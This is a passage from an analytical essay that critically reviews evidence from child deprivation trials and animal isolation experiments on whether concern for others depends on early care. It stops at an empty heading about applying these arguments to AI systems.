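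In contrast to the good results, parents reported poorer executive function in children who had lived with the changes for longer. Julian suggests that these children may have been more independent, creative and expressive, which a parent could score as poor self-control. This is possible, but Julian proposed it after the fact, and the way parents fill in forms could equally explain the good results. The two reports also conflict on problem behaviour. The dissertation links longer exposure to fewer problems in the training-only group, but the later article links it to more.

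In *The development of children placed into different types of Russian families*, McCall, Muhamedrahimov and colleagues followed 135 children who went to relatives or other families in Russia. The children had left the three homes at very different stages of development, but after an average of nearly three years in a family, they differed in fewer ways than the researchers had expected. Those from the reorganized home still showed less indiscriminate friendliness, aggression and defiance.

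Lower aggression is the closest these studies come to a result about values. Children who had known the same few adults may have cared more about other people, but they may instead have controlled their tempers better or spent their early years in smaller groups where hitting got them less. The social skills test used in the homes does not help to decide between these explanations, because it covers how a child deals with others, expresses emotion and copes. The studies did not test whether children would give up something they wanted for someone else.

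The differences narrowed, so a family seems to have made up for much of what the children from the unchanged home had missed, as it did for the attachments of Tizard's adopted children. If children needed a steady caregiver in their first year or two to develop normally with other people, these children should have remained far behind.

### When missing care causes general damage

Children in the reorganized St. Petersburg home also grew faster. In the early figures, those without disabilities were on average 3.5 centimetres taller and 0.8 kilograms heavier than predicted, and their head circumference was 0.8 centimetres larger. The 21 children with moderate disabilities were on average 9.9 centimetres taller than predicted. That is close to a year's growth for a toddler, so the prediction for this small group was probably too low. The result for the larger group is more believable, and it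 fits other evidence that neglect can stunt children who have enough food.

Groark and colleagues argue that diet was not responsible, because an analysis before the project had found the children's food adequate. But a home can provide enough food without every baby eating enough of it. Caregivers had been finishing feeds in a few minutes without speaking. In the new mixed-age groups, they could take their time with an infant while the older children played, so the babies may have eaten more. Even then, the babies would have grown because of a change in how caregivers treated them.

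These children had been small and slow to develop, which looks like general developmental damage, and better care reduced it. Missing social input can therefore be a cause of general damage as well as an alternative explanation to it. A child's small size or low test score does not rule out missing social input as the reason for a lack of concern.

Children who had no steady caregiver but otherwise developed normally would best test the claim about values. If having a steady caregiver affects values only by keeping development normal, these children should care about others as much as anyone else does. If being cared for also teaches children that other people matter, they should care less, unless something later makes up for the loss.

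Tizard's nursery children come closest to that case, since they had normal IQs and dozens of caregivers. Their later trouble with friends is evidence that a lack of steady care can harm relationships without lowering intelligence. It is not yet evidence that they cared less about people. Inattention, which also occurs in children of normal intelligence, could explain some of the trouble.

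## Using randomized trials of care, teaching and mentoring

Tizard's nursery children may have differed from their classmates before they entered a nursery, and a similar doubt affects most comparisons of deprived children with other children. Random assignment removes this doubt. If researchers draw lots to decide who receives better care, children with a difficult temperament, a callous parent or a mother who drank during pregnancy will be about equally common in both groups, as will children whom adoptive families would have passed over. The researchers don't need to measure these factors or even think of them, and the usual margins of error allow for chance differences.

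Before researchers in the Bucharest trial drew names to divide the institutional children into two groups, institution staff rated how easily each child became upset. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (Niu, Buzzell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the institutional children scored clearly higher than children living with their own families, but the two groups formed by the draw hardly differed (p = 0.72).

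Random assignment does not separate the effects of a treatment's parts. The Bucharest researchers advertised for foster parents, screened the applicants and chose 56 families. Social workers, with regular advice from American clinicians, then helped the families understand each child's behaviour in light of the child's time in the institution. The trial tests this support together with everything else that changes when a child joins a family.

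Both groups had also lived in institutions before the trial began. The foster children joined their families at 22.6 months on average, so the trial cannot show what the first year of life contributed. If concern for others depended entirely on care in that year, both groups would lack it and would not differ. They would also not differ if early care had no effect on concern.

As the children grew up, the two groups' lives became more alike. The researchers kept no child in an institution for the sake of the study, and all but 13 of the usual-care children had moved to a family by age 18. By the last assessment, 37 of the 65 foster children had left their original foster family. As with growth and language, these moves probably make the benefit of family life look smaller than it is.

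### Callousness in the Bucharest trial

The trial's most direct evidence about values is a callousness questionnaire that caregivers filled in when the children were nearly 13. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) reports scores for 95 of the 136 children in the trial and for 50 children who had always lived with their families. The children from institutions scored higher on average than the family-reared children. Average scores did not differ significantly between the foster care and usual care groups.

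With 95 children, a difference has to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be significant, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But a non-significant result does rule out a very large one, roughly any average benefit above 0.8 standard deviations.

Foster care seemed to make more difference at the top of the scale. Pasalich and colleagues report that the usual-care children were 7.20 times as likely as the foster children to score more than two standard deviations above the sample's average. If scores followed a bell curve, only about three of the 145 children would score that high, though a lopsided distribution would add a few more.

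The likely counts can be worked out from the odds ratio. If six of 46 usual-care children and one of 49 foster children scored above the cut-off, the ratio would be exactly 7.20, and the groups would add up to the 95 children assessed. An analysis that adjusted for sex or age could produce the same ratio from somewhat different counts, but the real ones are probably about this small. With the reconstructed counts, the ratio's 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 62, and an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.05. One more foster child above the cut-off would have lowered the ratio to 3.5.

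The cut-off result is consistent with the result for the averages. Five extra children scoring 2.5 standard deviations above the mean would raise the average of a group of 46 by only 0.27 standard deviations, a difference the trial would usually fail to detect. Foster care may therefore have prevented a few extreme cases without changing most children's scores. However, a history of institutional care did not predict scoring above the cut-off, although we would expect it to if staying in an institution made some children extremely callous. Foster care may have hidden the difference by protecting half of the institutional group, or there may be too few children for either comparison to be reliable.

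The result for boys is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a cut-off. Boys in foster care had significantly lower scores than boys in usual care. If about half of the 95 children were boys, there were about 24 in each group, and a difference would have to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be significant. A significant result in such a small group will often exaggerate the real effect, because smaller and more accurate estimates would not have been significant.

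It is also unclear why foster care would help only boys. Girls in the institutions missed the same care, so if children in general learn concern from responsive adults, foster care should have helped girls too. Girls may have had less room to improve. In the Spanish comparison sample described by Pasalich and colleagues, girls averaged 1.24 on a scale of callous-unemotional traits and boys averaged 1.51. Foster care may instead have helped both sexes a little, with chance making the benefit look larger in boys. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combined five other kinds of psychological problem and found no significant difference between boys and girls in the benefit of foster care.

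Humphreys and colleagues then examined which part of foster care had helped the boys. How well caregivers responded to the boys' distress at 42 months statistically accounted for foster care's effect on their callousness at age 12, while the caregivers' warmth did not. This result fits the idea that children learn to care about suffering by having someone care about theirs, but it also fits the simpler idea that comfort matters because it keeps the stress system working properly.

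But the trial did not randomize responsiveness. A boy who shows his distress clearly and calms down when held is easier to respond to, and he may also have been more likely to grow up caring about others. The result also does not show that responsiveness mattered more than warmth. Caregivers who have one quality usually have the other, and with so few boys, which one reached statistical significance could be due to chance.

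Other studies suggest that warmth matters. *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous unemotional traits* reports that young children had fewer callous-unemotional traits if their mothers had been sensitive to their distress or had shown them positive regard. Secure attachment made no difference. Pasalich, Witkiewitz and colleagues (2016), in *Indirect effects of the Fast Track intervention on conduct disorder symptoms*, describe distinct pathways, involving discipline and warmth, through which an American prevention programme affected conduct disorder and callous-unemotional traits.

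Random assignment could not prevent two further problems. About 30 per cent of the children had no callousness score at 12, and if the most troubled ones dropped out of one group more than the other, the groups would no longer be equivalent. The raters may also have differed between the groups. Niu and colleagues explain that at 16, a parent or foster parent rated the adolescents who lived in families, while a member of staff rated those in group care. If the same was true at 12, more of the usual-care children had a rater who was responsible for many children and might see little of their affection.

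These findings are modest evidence that better care reduced callousness in some children. The difference in boys' average scores deserves the most weight. The ratio of 7.20 adds little, since it comes from the same questionnaires and probably from about seven children. The finding about responsiveness is a good hypothesis for another trial to test.

### What else foster care changed

The pooled analysis makes it possible to compare callousness with outcomes that the researchers measured much more thoroughly. It uses 7,088 observations of 130 children between the ages of two and a half and 18. The table gives each effect in standard deviations. For the psychological problems, a negative number means foster care reduced symptoms.

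| Outcome | Effect of foster care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive attachment disorder | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Disinhibited social engagement | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Aggression, defiance and similar problems | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
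| ADHD symptoms | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |
| Brain electrical activity (alpha power) | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |

The effects on IQ, growth and attachment are far better established than the effect on callousness, because they appeared across repeated assessments and stayed about the same size as the children grew up. If foster care had reduced average callousness by as much as it reduced disinhibited engagement (0.35), a single assessment of 95 children would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant difference in average callousness therefore doesn't show that concern for others responds less to care than IQ does.

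Foster care improved both cognition and growth, so recovery from general developmental damage could explain any improvement in callousness. Two findings count against this explanation, though neither is precise enough to be decisive. Foster care hardly changed ADHD symptoms, so better attention is probably not why the foster boys seemed more caring. Foster care also raised IQ more in girls than in boys, but the improvement in callousness appeared in boys. If higher intelligence had made the foster children more caring, the girls should have improved the most.

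A change in mood is harder to rule out. Niu and colleagues measured irritability at about age 16 on a scale from 0 to 12. The usual-care group averaged 3.8, the foster-care group 2.6 and the family-reared group 1.3. The difference between the two randomized groups was significant (p = 0.04) and remained after adjustment for how easily the children became upset before the trial. If the usual-care children were already more irritable at age 12, caregivers may have scored their irritability as a lack of concern.

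### Five years of teaching and a game about fairness

Some researchers have tried to teach concern directly. Pasalich and colleagues describe a trial of compassion training for American adolescents in foster care, who were nearly 15 on average. For six weeks they met in groups to practise mindfulness, empathy and acceptance of others. Afterwards, their self-ratings of callousness were no lower than those of adolescents still on the waiting list. The researchers lost the parents' ratings through an error in data collection, so the result depends on the adolescents' own ratings. Six weeks of training is also brief compared with almost 15 years of earlier experience.

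The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina provided much more, and started much earlier. Between 1972 and 1977, researchers enrolled newborns from poor families who faced several other risks. They paired families with similar levels of risk and randomly assigned one family from each pair to the programme. Of the 111 children, 57 attended a childcare centre for eight hours a day, five days a week, from the first months of life until they started school. Each teacher looked after three infants.

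Sparling, Ramey and Ramey (2021), in *Mental Health and Social Development Effects of the Abecedarian Approach*, describe how the teachers treated a baby's glances and gestures as turns in a conversation. The teachers also read books with the children and asked them questions, played games suited to each child's level, and talked to the children and showed them affection during meals and nappy changes. The children still went home to their mothers. When researchers put a child in a room with both the mother and a favourite teacher, the child overwhelmingly stayed near the mother. The control children had families too, so the trial tests the effect of adding skilled teaching to family life.

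*Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* (Luo, Hétu and colleagues, 2018) reports how 78 of the participants, then aged 39 to 45, played two economic games. In one, the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $20, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Each participant responded to 60 offers, supposedly from 60 different people but actually from a computer, and received the money from one round chosen at random.

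The striking result comes from only 40 of the 78 participants, 25 from the taught group and 15 controls. They played one version of the game, in which the middle 20 offers averaged $12.

| Offer to the participant | Taught group rejected | Control group rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 | 48.3% | 42.7% |
| $10 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| More than $10 | 43.4% | 4.5% |

Most people dislike unfair offers that leave them worse off. The taught group also turned down many offers that were unfair in their own favour. They accepted nearly all the equal offers, so they had clearly understood the rules. They also rated $10 offers as more pleasant than larger ones, while the controls rated both about equally.

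The players gave up real money, but not much. Each round had a one in 60 chance of counting, so rejecting $12 cost a player 20 cents on average. The groups were also small. The published margins of error imply that most of the taught players rejected either nearly all of the $12 offers or nearly none, so the result comes mainly from about 11 people who consistently said no. Almost no controls did the same, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the effect could have looked much smaller if a handful of the participants had been different people.

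It is also unclear which value the rejections express. A player who turns down $12 takes $8 away from someone who has just made a generous offer, so kindness towards that person cannot be the reason. Luo and colleagues describe the players with a formula from economics, in which the utility of receiving s dollars is:

U(s) = s − α × max(10 − s, 0) − β × max(s − 10, 0)

Here α measures how much the player minds each dollar below an equal share, and β how much they mind each dollar above it. An offer of $12 has a utility of 12 − 2β, so a player would rather have nothing only if β is more than 6, meaning that being one dollar ahead bothers them more than losing six dollars would. Few people feel that strongly about a small advantage, which suggests that the players were also thinking about something else.

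The players who rejected generous offers may have wanted to enforce a norm of equal shares, which is the reason most people gave for rejecting such offers in an earlier study that Luo and colleagues cite. Or they may have been wary of gifts, like people in some small societies who refuse generous offers because they do not want to owe anything. That wariness would be closer than a concern for fairness to the mistrust that adoptees showed in the trust game.

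The other game provided weaker evidence that the programme had changed participants' values. Participants repeatedly decided how much of $20 to invest with a partner, who received three times that amount and chose how much to return. The taught group invested 50.6 per cent on average and the controls 45.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a computational model, the taught group appeared to plan further ahead, but the difference was significant only in comparison with 252 adults from Roanoke, Virginia, who had not taken part in the original trial, and not in comparison with the randomized controls. The taught group's estimated level of theory of mind was also lower than the controls', so better theory of mind is unlikely to explain the rejections in the first game.

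Many parts of the Abecedarian programme other than teaching could explain the differences between the two groups. Both groups received nutritional help, health care and family support in early childhood, which makes hunger and untreated illness less likely explanations. But the taught group also received free paediatric care and food at the centre. Unlike the Jamaican trial, the Abecedarian trial did not vary food and teaching separately.

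The programme also had lasting effects on cognition and education, which might explain how the taught group played. By the time of the games, 98 per cent of the taught group had finished high school, against 75 per cent of the controls, and 93 per cent had savings accounts, against 67 per cent. Someone with savings can more easily afford to turn down $12. Luo and colleagues adjusted the comparison for gender but not for IQ or income. They found no association between education and how people played, which is some evidence against this explanation, though a weak association would be hard to detect in so few people. Adjusting for IQ or income would not have settled the matter, because the programme may have affected both, and adjusting for them could create the kind of bias seen in the worked example.

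### Mentors and preschools

A mentor changes less of a child's life than a foster family or five years of full-day teaching. In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2016), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues found that elementary school children's prosociality, or readiness to help, share with and trust others, was related to their family's social and economic status, how intensively mother and child interacted, and the mother's attitudes towards helping. These associations could be partly genetic, so the researchers also randomly assigned some children a mentor for one year and continued to follow them for two years.

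The children with mentors became more prosocial than those without. According to tbd.community's *Study Shows That Mentoring Eliminates Social Inequality*, a news report on the trial, the mentors were volunteers who each met with one child, and the programme completely removed some of the disadvantages associated with a poorer background.

The mentoring result is better evidence for a specific effect of social input than the Bucharest result, because occasional meetings with a volunteer can hardly make a child taller, repair damage from before birth or end years of hunger. But a mentor could still improve a child's mood, language or confidence, any of which might make the child more willing to share. The child may also have learned what adults like to see and behaved that way when researchers were watching.

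Cappelen, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Early Education on Social Preferences*, found that different programmes can change children's values in different ways. Several years after the programmes, at seven or eight, children who had attended preschool were more egalitarian in their view of what is fair. A parenting programme that other families took part in instead made children place more importance on efficiency relative to fairness.

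Suppose a child can give two other children five sweets each, or give one of them ten and the other four. A child who cares most about equality will choose the first option, and a child who cares most about efficiency will choose the second because it provides four more sweets in total. Both consider other people's interests, so their choices don't place them on a single scale from few values to many. If the two children had been in different programmes, this difference would not show that one programme supplied values and the other failed to.

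### Why changing a value does not show that an input is necessary

The mentoring and preschool trials show that social input can influence what children care about, but not that children would care about nothing without it. Almost all of the children already had families, friends and years of conversation, and the researchers measured the effect of adding to that.

Suppose a child's concern score depends on how many hours of attentive company the child gets each day, and a programme increases those hours from four to five. The table gives three invented ways company could affect concern.

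| | 0 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpful but unnecessary** | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| **Necessary, and more helps** | 0 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| **Necessary, but two hours is enough** | 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the first two cases the programme raises concern by 5 points, but we cannot tell from that result whether a child with no company would score 30 or zero. In the third case the programme has no effect, although a child could not develop any concern without company. A trial among well-cared-for children can therefore find an effect when the input is unnecessary and find none when it is essential. The same is true of vitamins, which Levy uses as a comparison. Giving vitamin C to people who already get enough will not show that they would fall ill without any.

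The Abecedarian controls rarely rejected offers that favoured them, but most people in such experiments accept generous offers, and the adults from Roanoke rejected even fewer. The controls also rejected more than four in ten of the offers that were unfair to them. The teaching may have given some people an unusually strict view of fairness, but people who went without it still had values.

A trial that starts with severely deprived children is more informative. In the table, moving from one hour of company to four raises concern by 15 points if company is merely helpful, by 30 in the second case and by 25 in the third. If concern for others depended entirely on care that the Bucharest institutions failed to provide, foster care might have made a dramatic difference to average callousness, but it did not. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, but the evidence is limited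 because the usual-care children did get some attention, many of them later joined families, and the foster children may have entered foster care after the most important months.

Even a large benefit from foster care would not prove that a child needs a foster parent, because a grandparent, an older sibling or a devoted nurse might have provided the same experience. The experience itself could still be necessary, but to test that, researchers would have to prevent a child from getting it from anyone, which would be unethical.

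## Removing one input at a time in animal experiments

Researchers can control the upbringing of young monkeys, rats and mice more closely than that of children in any trial. They can give every animal the same food, warmth and medical care while withholding one kind of contact, then restore it later to see what recovers. They can also divide a litter between groups, so that an inherited or prenatal problem is unlikely to explain the results.

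### Cloth and wire mothers

In the 1950s most psychologists thought that infants came to love their mothers because mothers fed them. The psychologist Harry Harlow tested this with rhesus monkeys in *The Nature of Love* (1958). He had already taken more than 60 infants from their mothers within hours of birth and raised them on bottles. They were heavier and healthier than infants that stayed with their mothers, but they clung to the gauze nappies on the cage floor and threw tantrums when staff took the nappies away.

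Harlow gave each of eight newborn monkeys two heated artificial mothers, or surrogates. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. The cloth mother supplied the milk for four of the infants and the wire mother for the other four. Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. The infants that fed from the wire mother went to it less as they grew older, which is the opposite of what we would expect if attachment came from feeding.

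Other monkeys had only one surrogate. Those with a wire mother drank as much milk and gained as much weight as those with a cloth mother, so food intake cannot explain why the two groups behaved differently. *Attachment Theory*, a review of later research, adds that infants raised only with a wire mother became extremely upset when they met frightening new objects.

Heat mattered as well as texture. *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes a monkey that grew up with a warm surrogate. The monkey became less affectionate and less curious when researchers replaced the surrogate with a cold one, and recovered when they returned the warm one. Another monkey that started with a cold surrogate never became as affectionate, though two animals are weak evidence.

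Harlow also tested whether contact had to come early. He kept four monkeys without any surrogate until they were 250 days old, then attached a cloth mother and a wire mother to their cages. The monkeys screamed and kept away for a day or two. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother, about half as long as the first group had. About two months after it was introduced, they were half as distressed in a strange room when the cloth mother was there as when it was not. Harlow suspected that the delay had a lasting effect on clinging, but he had no monkeys of the same age that had always had a surrogate, so these four may have clung less simply because they were older and needed it less.

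A cloth-covered block does not respond to an infant, so these experiments isolated the feel of a caregiver's body from nearly everything else a caregiver does. They also measured where a frightened infant went for comfort. In separate experiments on how infants treated other monkeys, Harlow's laboratory removed much more social input.

### Monkeys raised alone or with peers

A monkey raised in total isolation cannot see, hear, smell or touch other monkeys, while one raised in partial isolation can do all of these except touch them. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, a review of primate research, notes that ethical rules would probably forbid the early experiments today.

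Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, summarise the effects of six months of total isolation. When the isolates met normal monkeys of their own age, they explored and played less and seldom approached the others, who often attacked them. As adults, the isolates behaved abnormally in sex, fighting and motherhood. Most of the females that became mothers ignored or abused their first infants, and several killed them. Arling and Harlow (1967), in *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, also found poor mothering in females that had grown up without their mothers or early contact with peers.

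These monkeys come close to the group that studies of children lack, one that had no social input at all. But total isolation also removes other inputs, including most of what there is to look at and listen to. Research on partial isolation suggests that isolation does not simply cause general brain damage. *Differential effect of early enrichment and deprivation on learning* (Gluck, Harlow and Schiltz, 1973) compared partly isolated monkeys with monkeys from enriched surroundings. The isolates did worse on complex puzzles in which they had to pick the odd one out, but about as well on simpler tests of learning and memory.

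Peers can replace part of what a mother provides. *Persistent Effects of Peer Rearing on Abnormal and Species-Appropriate Activities* (2016) examined macaques raised in a nursery with two peers and a surrogate. As adults living in groups, they still had more abnormal habits than mother-reared macaques, but their social behaviour was not lastingly different. Motherhood may be more sensitive to peer rearing. In *Multigenerational Social Housing and Group-Rearing Enhance Female Reproductive Success*, peer-reared females in mixed-age groups gave birth as often as group-reared females, but fewer of their infants survived. This may be because they mothered poorly or because other monkeys kidnapped more of their infants.

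Comparisons with mother-reared monkeys do not hold diet constant, because only those infants drink their mother's milk. A study of rearing and health in monkeys, reported in Discover, offers a partial check on the effect of milk. Neither surrogate-reared nor peer-reared males had been breastfed, but only the surrogate-reared males were ill more often than mother-reared males.

Cross-fostering, in which infants grow up with another mother, separates upbringing from heredity. According to Science News' *Mother Knows Worst*, 9 of 16 female monkeys reared by abusive mothers went on to abuse their own infants, and 4 of those 9 were born to nonabusive mothers. None of the 15 reared by nonabusive mothers became abusive. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. However, the cause here was harmful care rather than missing care. *Long-Term Effects of Adverse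 Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function* describes a stricter version in which researchers randomly assigned newborn macaques to competent or maltreating foster mothers to study the infants' stress hormones.

Abnormal social behaviour alone does not show that a social input was missing. *Abnormal social development of protein-malnourished rhesus monkeys* (1972) compared five monkeys on a diet very low in protein with five on an adequate diet. The malnourished monkeys were more aggressive and often failed to respond when others approached them. An observer who didn't know about their diet might have thought they had grown up alone.

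### Younger monkeys as therapists

Harlow and Suomi gave several kinds of company to monkeys that had spent their first six months alone. If isolation had destroyed the monkeys' ability to be social, later company should not restore it.

| Company after isolation | What it offered | What recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal monkeys of the same age | Play, but also attacks | Some play, mostly between isolates |
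| A heated cloth surrogate, then another isolate | Contact, but no skilled playmate | Clumsy play, with little progress after six months |
| Normal monkeys three months younger | Clinging and play, without attacks | Nearly all the social behaviour tested |

The younger monkeys, which the researchers called therapists, were at an age when infants still cling to others and are just learning to play. For the first month, each of the four isolates spent two hours with one of the four therapists on three days a week. The isolates at first huddled in a corner, and the therapists went over and clung to them. Within a week the isolates were clinging back, and within two weeks they were playing. The researchers then gradually replaced these meetings with playroom sessions for two isolates and two therapists, and by the age of one the isolates were hard to tell from the therapists. *Monkey Psychiatrists*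 likewise reports that isolates' disturbed behaviour had almost disappeared after six months with therapists.

All four isolates were male and all four therapists were female. Young females mostly chase each other, while young males wrestle. By the end the isolates were wrestling, which nobody had shown them, so they were not just copying what they saw. Company seems to have brought out behavior the males were already predisposed to.

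The experiment had no matched group of isolates without therapists, so the evidence for the treatment depends on a comparison with earlier isolates. Those isolates did so much worse that the comparison is convincing. The researchers also tested the treated isolates with the same small, familiar playmates that had served as therapists, which is an easier test than meeting strangers or raising an infant.

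Some of the abusive mothers improved too. Their infants kept trying to cling despite being pushed away. The mothers eventually let them, and from about the fourth month punished them less than normal mothers would. They were adequate or good mothers to their later infants, but their sexual behaviour remained abnormal. These mothers may have been less damaged from the start, since the infants of the most violent mothers did not live long enough to keep trying.

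The therapist result is mixed evidence for the claim about human values. Monkeys needed company to become socially normal, which supports the idea that some social input is necessary. But that input could come after six months without any, and from infants instead of a mother. Monkeys isolated for a full year did worse and didn't recover even limited play when they met normal peers.

### Rat pups fed without a mother

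Researchers can separate inputs more finely in rats. They can take a pup from the nest, feed it through a tube, keep it warm, and stroke it to imitate a mother's licking. The psychologist Alison Fleming and her colleagues used this method to vary touch while keeping nutrition constant.

In *Intergenerational effects of complete maternal deprivation and replacement stimulation on maternal behavior*, Gonzalez, Lovic and colleagues (2001) divided female rat pups from each litter between four groups. From day 4 to day 20, two groups were reared artificially, one with minimal stroking and one with much more, while the other two stayed with their mothers. When the rats later had pups, the artificially reared mothers retrieved strays less often and licked and crouched over their pups less. They spent more time digging, climbing and chasing their tails.

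The main difference was between the rats with minimal stroking and those raised by their mothers. The rats with more stroking fell in between but did not differ significantly from either group, so this is only weak evidence that the extra stroking partly helped. The artificially reared rats raised their own daughters, and those daughters later showed the same deficits in mothering their pups.

Gonzalez and Fleming found signs of the same problem in juvenile rats. Those reared artificially licked pups less and had lower levels of a marker of recent neural activity in several brain areas, including one important for maternal behaviour. Rats that received minimal stroking differed most from the mother-reared rats.

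The best evidence against general damage is a study by Lévy, Melo and colleagues (2003), *Complete maternal deprivation affects social, but not spatial, learning in adult rats*. The artificially reared rats in it had all received stroking. As adults, they learned their way around as well as mother-reared rats did, but they did worse on three tests of social learning:

- They treated a young rat they had already met like a stranger.
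- Two weeks after spending time with pups, they were slower to care for pups again.
- They did not come to prefer a food that a familiar rat had eaten.

A rat with broad brain damage should have trouble in a maze as well. Studies of children from institutions have seldom found such a clear separation between impaired and intact abilities. The result also shows that stroking did not make up for everything the pups had missed. They had grown up without siblings or a mother. Melo, Lovic and colleagues report in *Maternal and littermate deprivation disrupts maternal behavior and social‐learning of food preference* that touch, the smell of the nest and the company of other pups could prevent the deficits in mothering and in learning about food. So pups needed some of these inputs, but not specifically a mother.

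Another rat experiment, reported in *A double dissociation of social and environmental stimulation* (2003), varied company and objects separately, much as the Jamaican trial varied play and food. Rats without company were slow to adjust when the rewarded choice in a task switched, while rats without objects to explore were slower to learn a water maze. Each effect appeared whether or not the rats also lacked the other kind of stimulation, and neither shortage caused a general impairment. But slowness to change habits is a cognitive problem, so company can affect thinking as well as social life.

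Artificial rearing can itself cause harm. *Early-life maternal care is required for the typical development of calming responses* reports trying it on several strains of mice, and in some strains no pups lived beyond the first week. The researchers continued with a strain that survived and gained weight steadily. Stroking their backs made ordinary pups drowsy and less stressed, but not pups raised without licking. If people are similar, a child who has rarely been held may get less comfort from being held later.

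### Isolating young mice

Most mouse experiments remove companions instead of mothers. The mice stay with their mothers until weaning, live alone for a limited time, and then live with others again. In *Juvenile Social Isolation Enhances the Activity of Inhibitory Neuronal Circuits* (Yamamuro, Yoshino and colleagues, 2020), the isolation lasted two weeks. The mice have plenty of food throughout, but a mouse living alone can't huddle with others for warmth.

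In *Dysregulation of prefrontal parvalbumin interneurons leads to adult aggression*, mice isolated in adolescence attacked sooner and for longer as adults and had less interest in other mice. Mice isolated as adults did not change in these ways. Loneliness alone therefore does not explain the effect, but the age difference may also arise because young animals are more easily harmed by stress.

Researchers have traced the effect to particular cells, such as parvalbumin interneurons, which restrain the activity of neighbouring cells. *Prefrontal parvalbumin interneurons require juvenile social experience to establish adult social behavior* reports that in normal mice, these interneurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex became active just before a mouse approached another, but not when the other mouse approached it. Juvenile isolation broke this link, but the isolated mice became more sociable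 when the researchers artificially activated the cells in adulthood. *Social circuits and their dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder*, a review, describes a similar result for a pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

These rescues are hard to reconcile with the idea that isolated mice lacked something they could only learn from other mice, because activating a group of cells does not supply that learning. Isolation seems to have left the mice with a working but underused capacity for social behavior. However, briefly activating the interneurons also prompts approach in mice that were never isolated, so the treatment may increase sociability without repairing what isolation damaged.

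In *Adolescent social isolation creates a latent vulnerability in maternal care*, Francis-Oliveira, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) mildly isolated female mice in late adolescence. A week after giving birth, these mice nursed and licked their pups less than other mothers did and took longer to retrieve them, but groomed themselves a normal amount. Their surviving pups gained weight normally and, as adults, did well on tests of anxiety and object memory, but were less interested in other mice. Normal growth with a mainly social deficit is what we would expect if poor care had a specific effect.

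When the isolated mothers shared a cage with experienced mothers for the first week, their care improved and their pups grew up sociable. The journal eLife nonetheless called the evidence incomplete, partly because the experienced mothers could reach the pups in the shared cages and may have looked after them as well as helping the isolated mothers.

### Isolation is also a source of stress

Even in these experiments, fear or stress remains a rival explanation. A young animal alone in a cage lacks company and is probably frightened too, since removing its caregiver also removes the animal that normally calms it. The adult offspring in Francis-Oliveira and colleagues' experiment had raised corticosterone, the main stress hormone in mice. Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026), in *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, found that isolated young mice avoided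 others largely because they were in a rigid, watchful state resembling anxiety. Counting approaches alone would have suggested that the mice were not interested in company.

Gonzalez and colleagues tried to separate the effects of early rearing and emotionality on mothering in rats by adjusting for how the adult rats behaved in an open space, a common test of emotionality. Early rearing and emotionality were each independently associated with mothering, which is some evidence that fearfulness does not fully explain the link between rearing and mothering. But emotionality may itself result from the rearing, so the adjustment has the same weakness as adjusting a deprived child's score for IQ.

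A cleaner test would keep an animal calm without giving it company, then observe how it treats others. The experiments with cloth surrogates came closest to this. The surrogates reduced the isolates' disturbed behaviour, but the monkeys' play was still clumsy six months after the researchers housed them in pairs. Being calm was apparently not enough for the monkeys to become socially skilled.

### From mothering and sociability to values

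Mothering is the behaviour in these experiments that is most like a value, because a mother that licks and retrieves her pups makes an effort for their benefit. Poor mothering is still ambiguous, because a rat that leaves a pup outside the nest may be afraid, may have forgotten what she learned from earlier pups, or may respond weakly to its smell. Sociability is less like a value. It is a matter of whether an animal wants company, and the adoptees who were friendliest towards strangers were not the most caring. Aggression is also hard to interpret, because it can come from fear.

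None of these experiments made an animal choose between something it wanted and the welfare of an unrelated companion. Researchers could run such a test on isolated animals, but they could not find out whether a monkey thinks an equal split is fair or would keep a promise to someone it disliked. People learn many of their principles through language and can reject the ones they were taught, and experiments that control a rat's diet and licking cannot reproduce this.

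Results also differ between species, and even between strains of the same species. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* describes a mouse version of Harlow's test, with one tunnel lined in soft cloth and one bare. After a day alone, mice of one strain preferred the cloth tunnel, and passing through it partly satisfied their need for company. Mice of another strain had no preference even after longer isolation. Since two strains of mouse can respond so differently to soft touch, a result from either is weak evidence about children.

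The animal experiments make one part of the argument about children more plausible, since they show that well-fed mammals can develop lasting social problems from a lack of company without a matching loss of general ability. Establishing whether a child's concern for strangers or sense of fairness depends on company in the same way requires evidence from people.

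## Judging arguments from deprived children to AI systems

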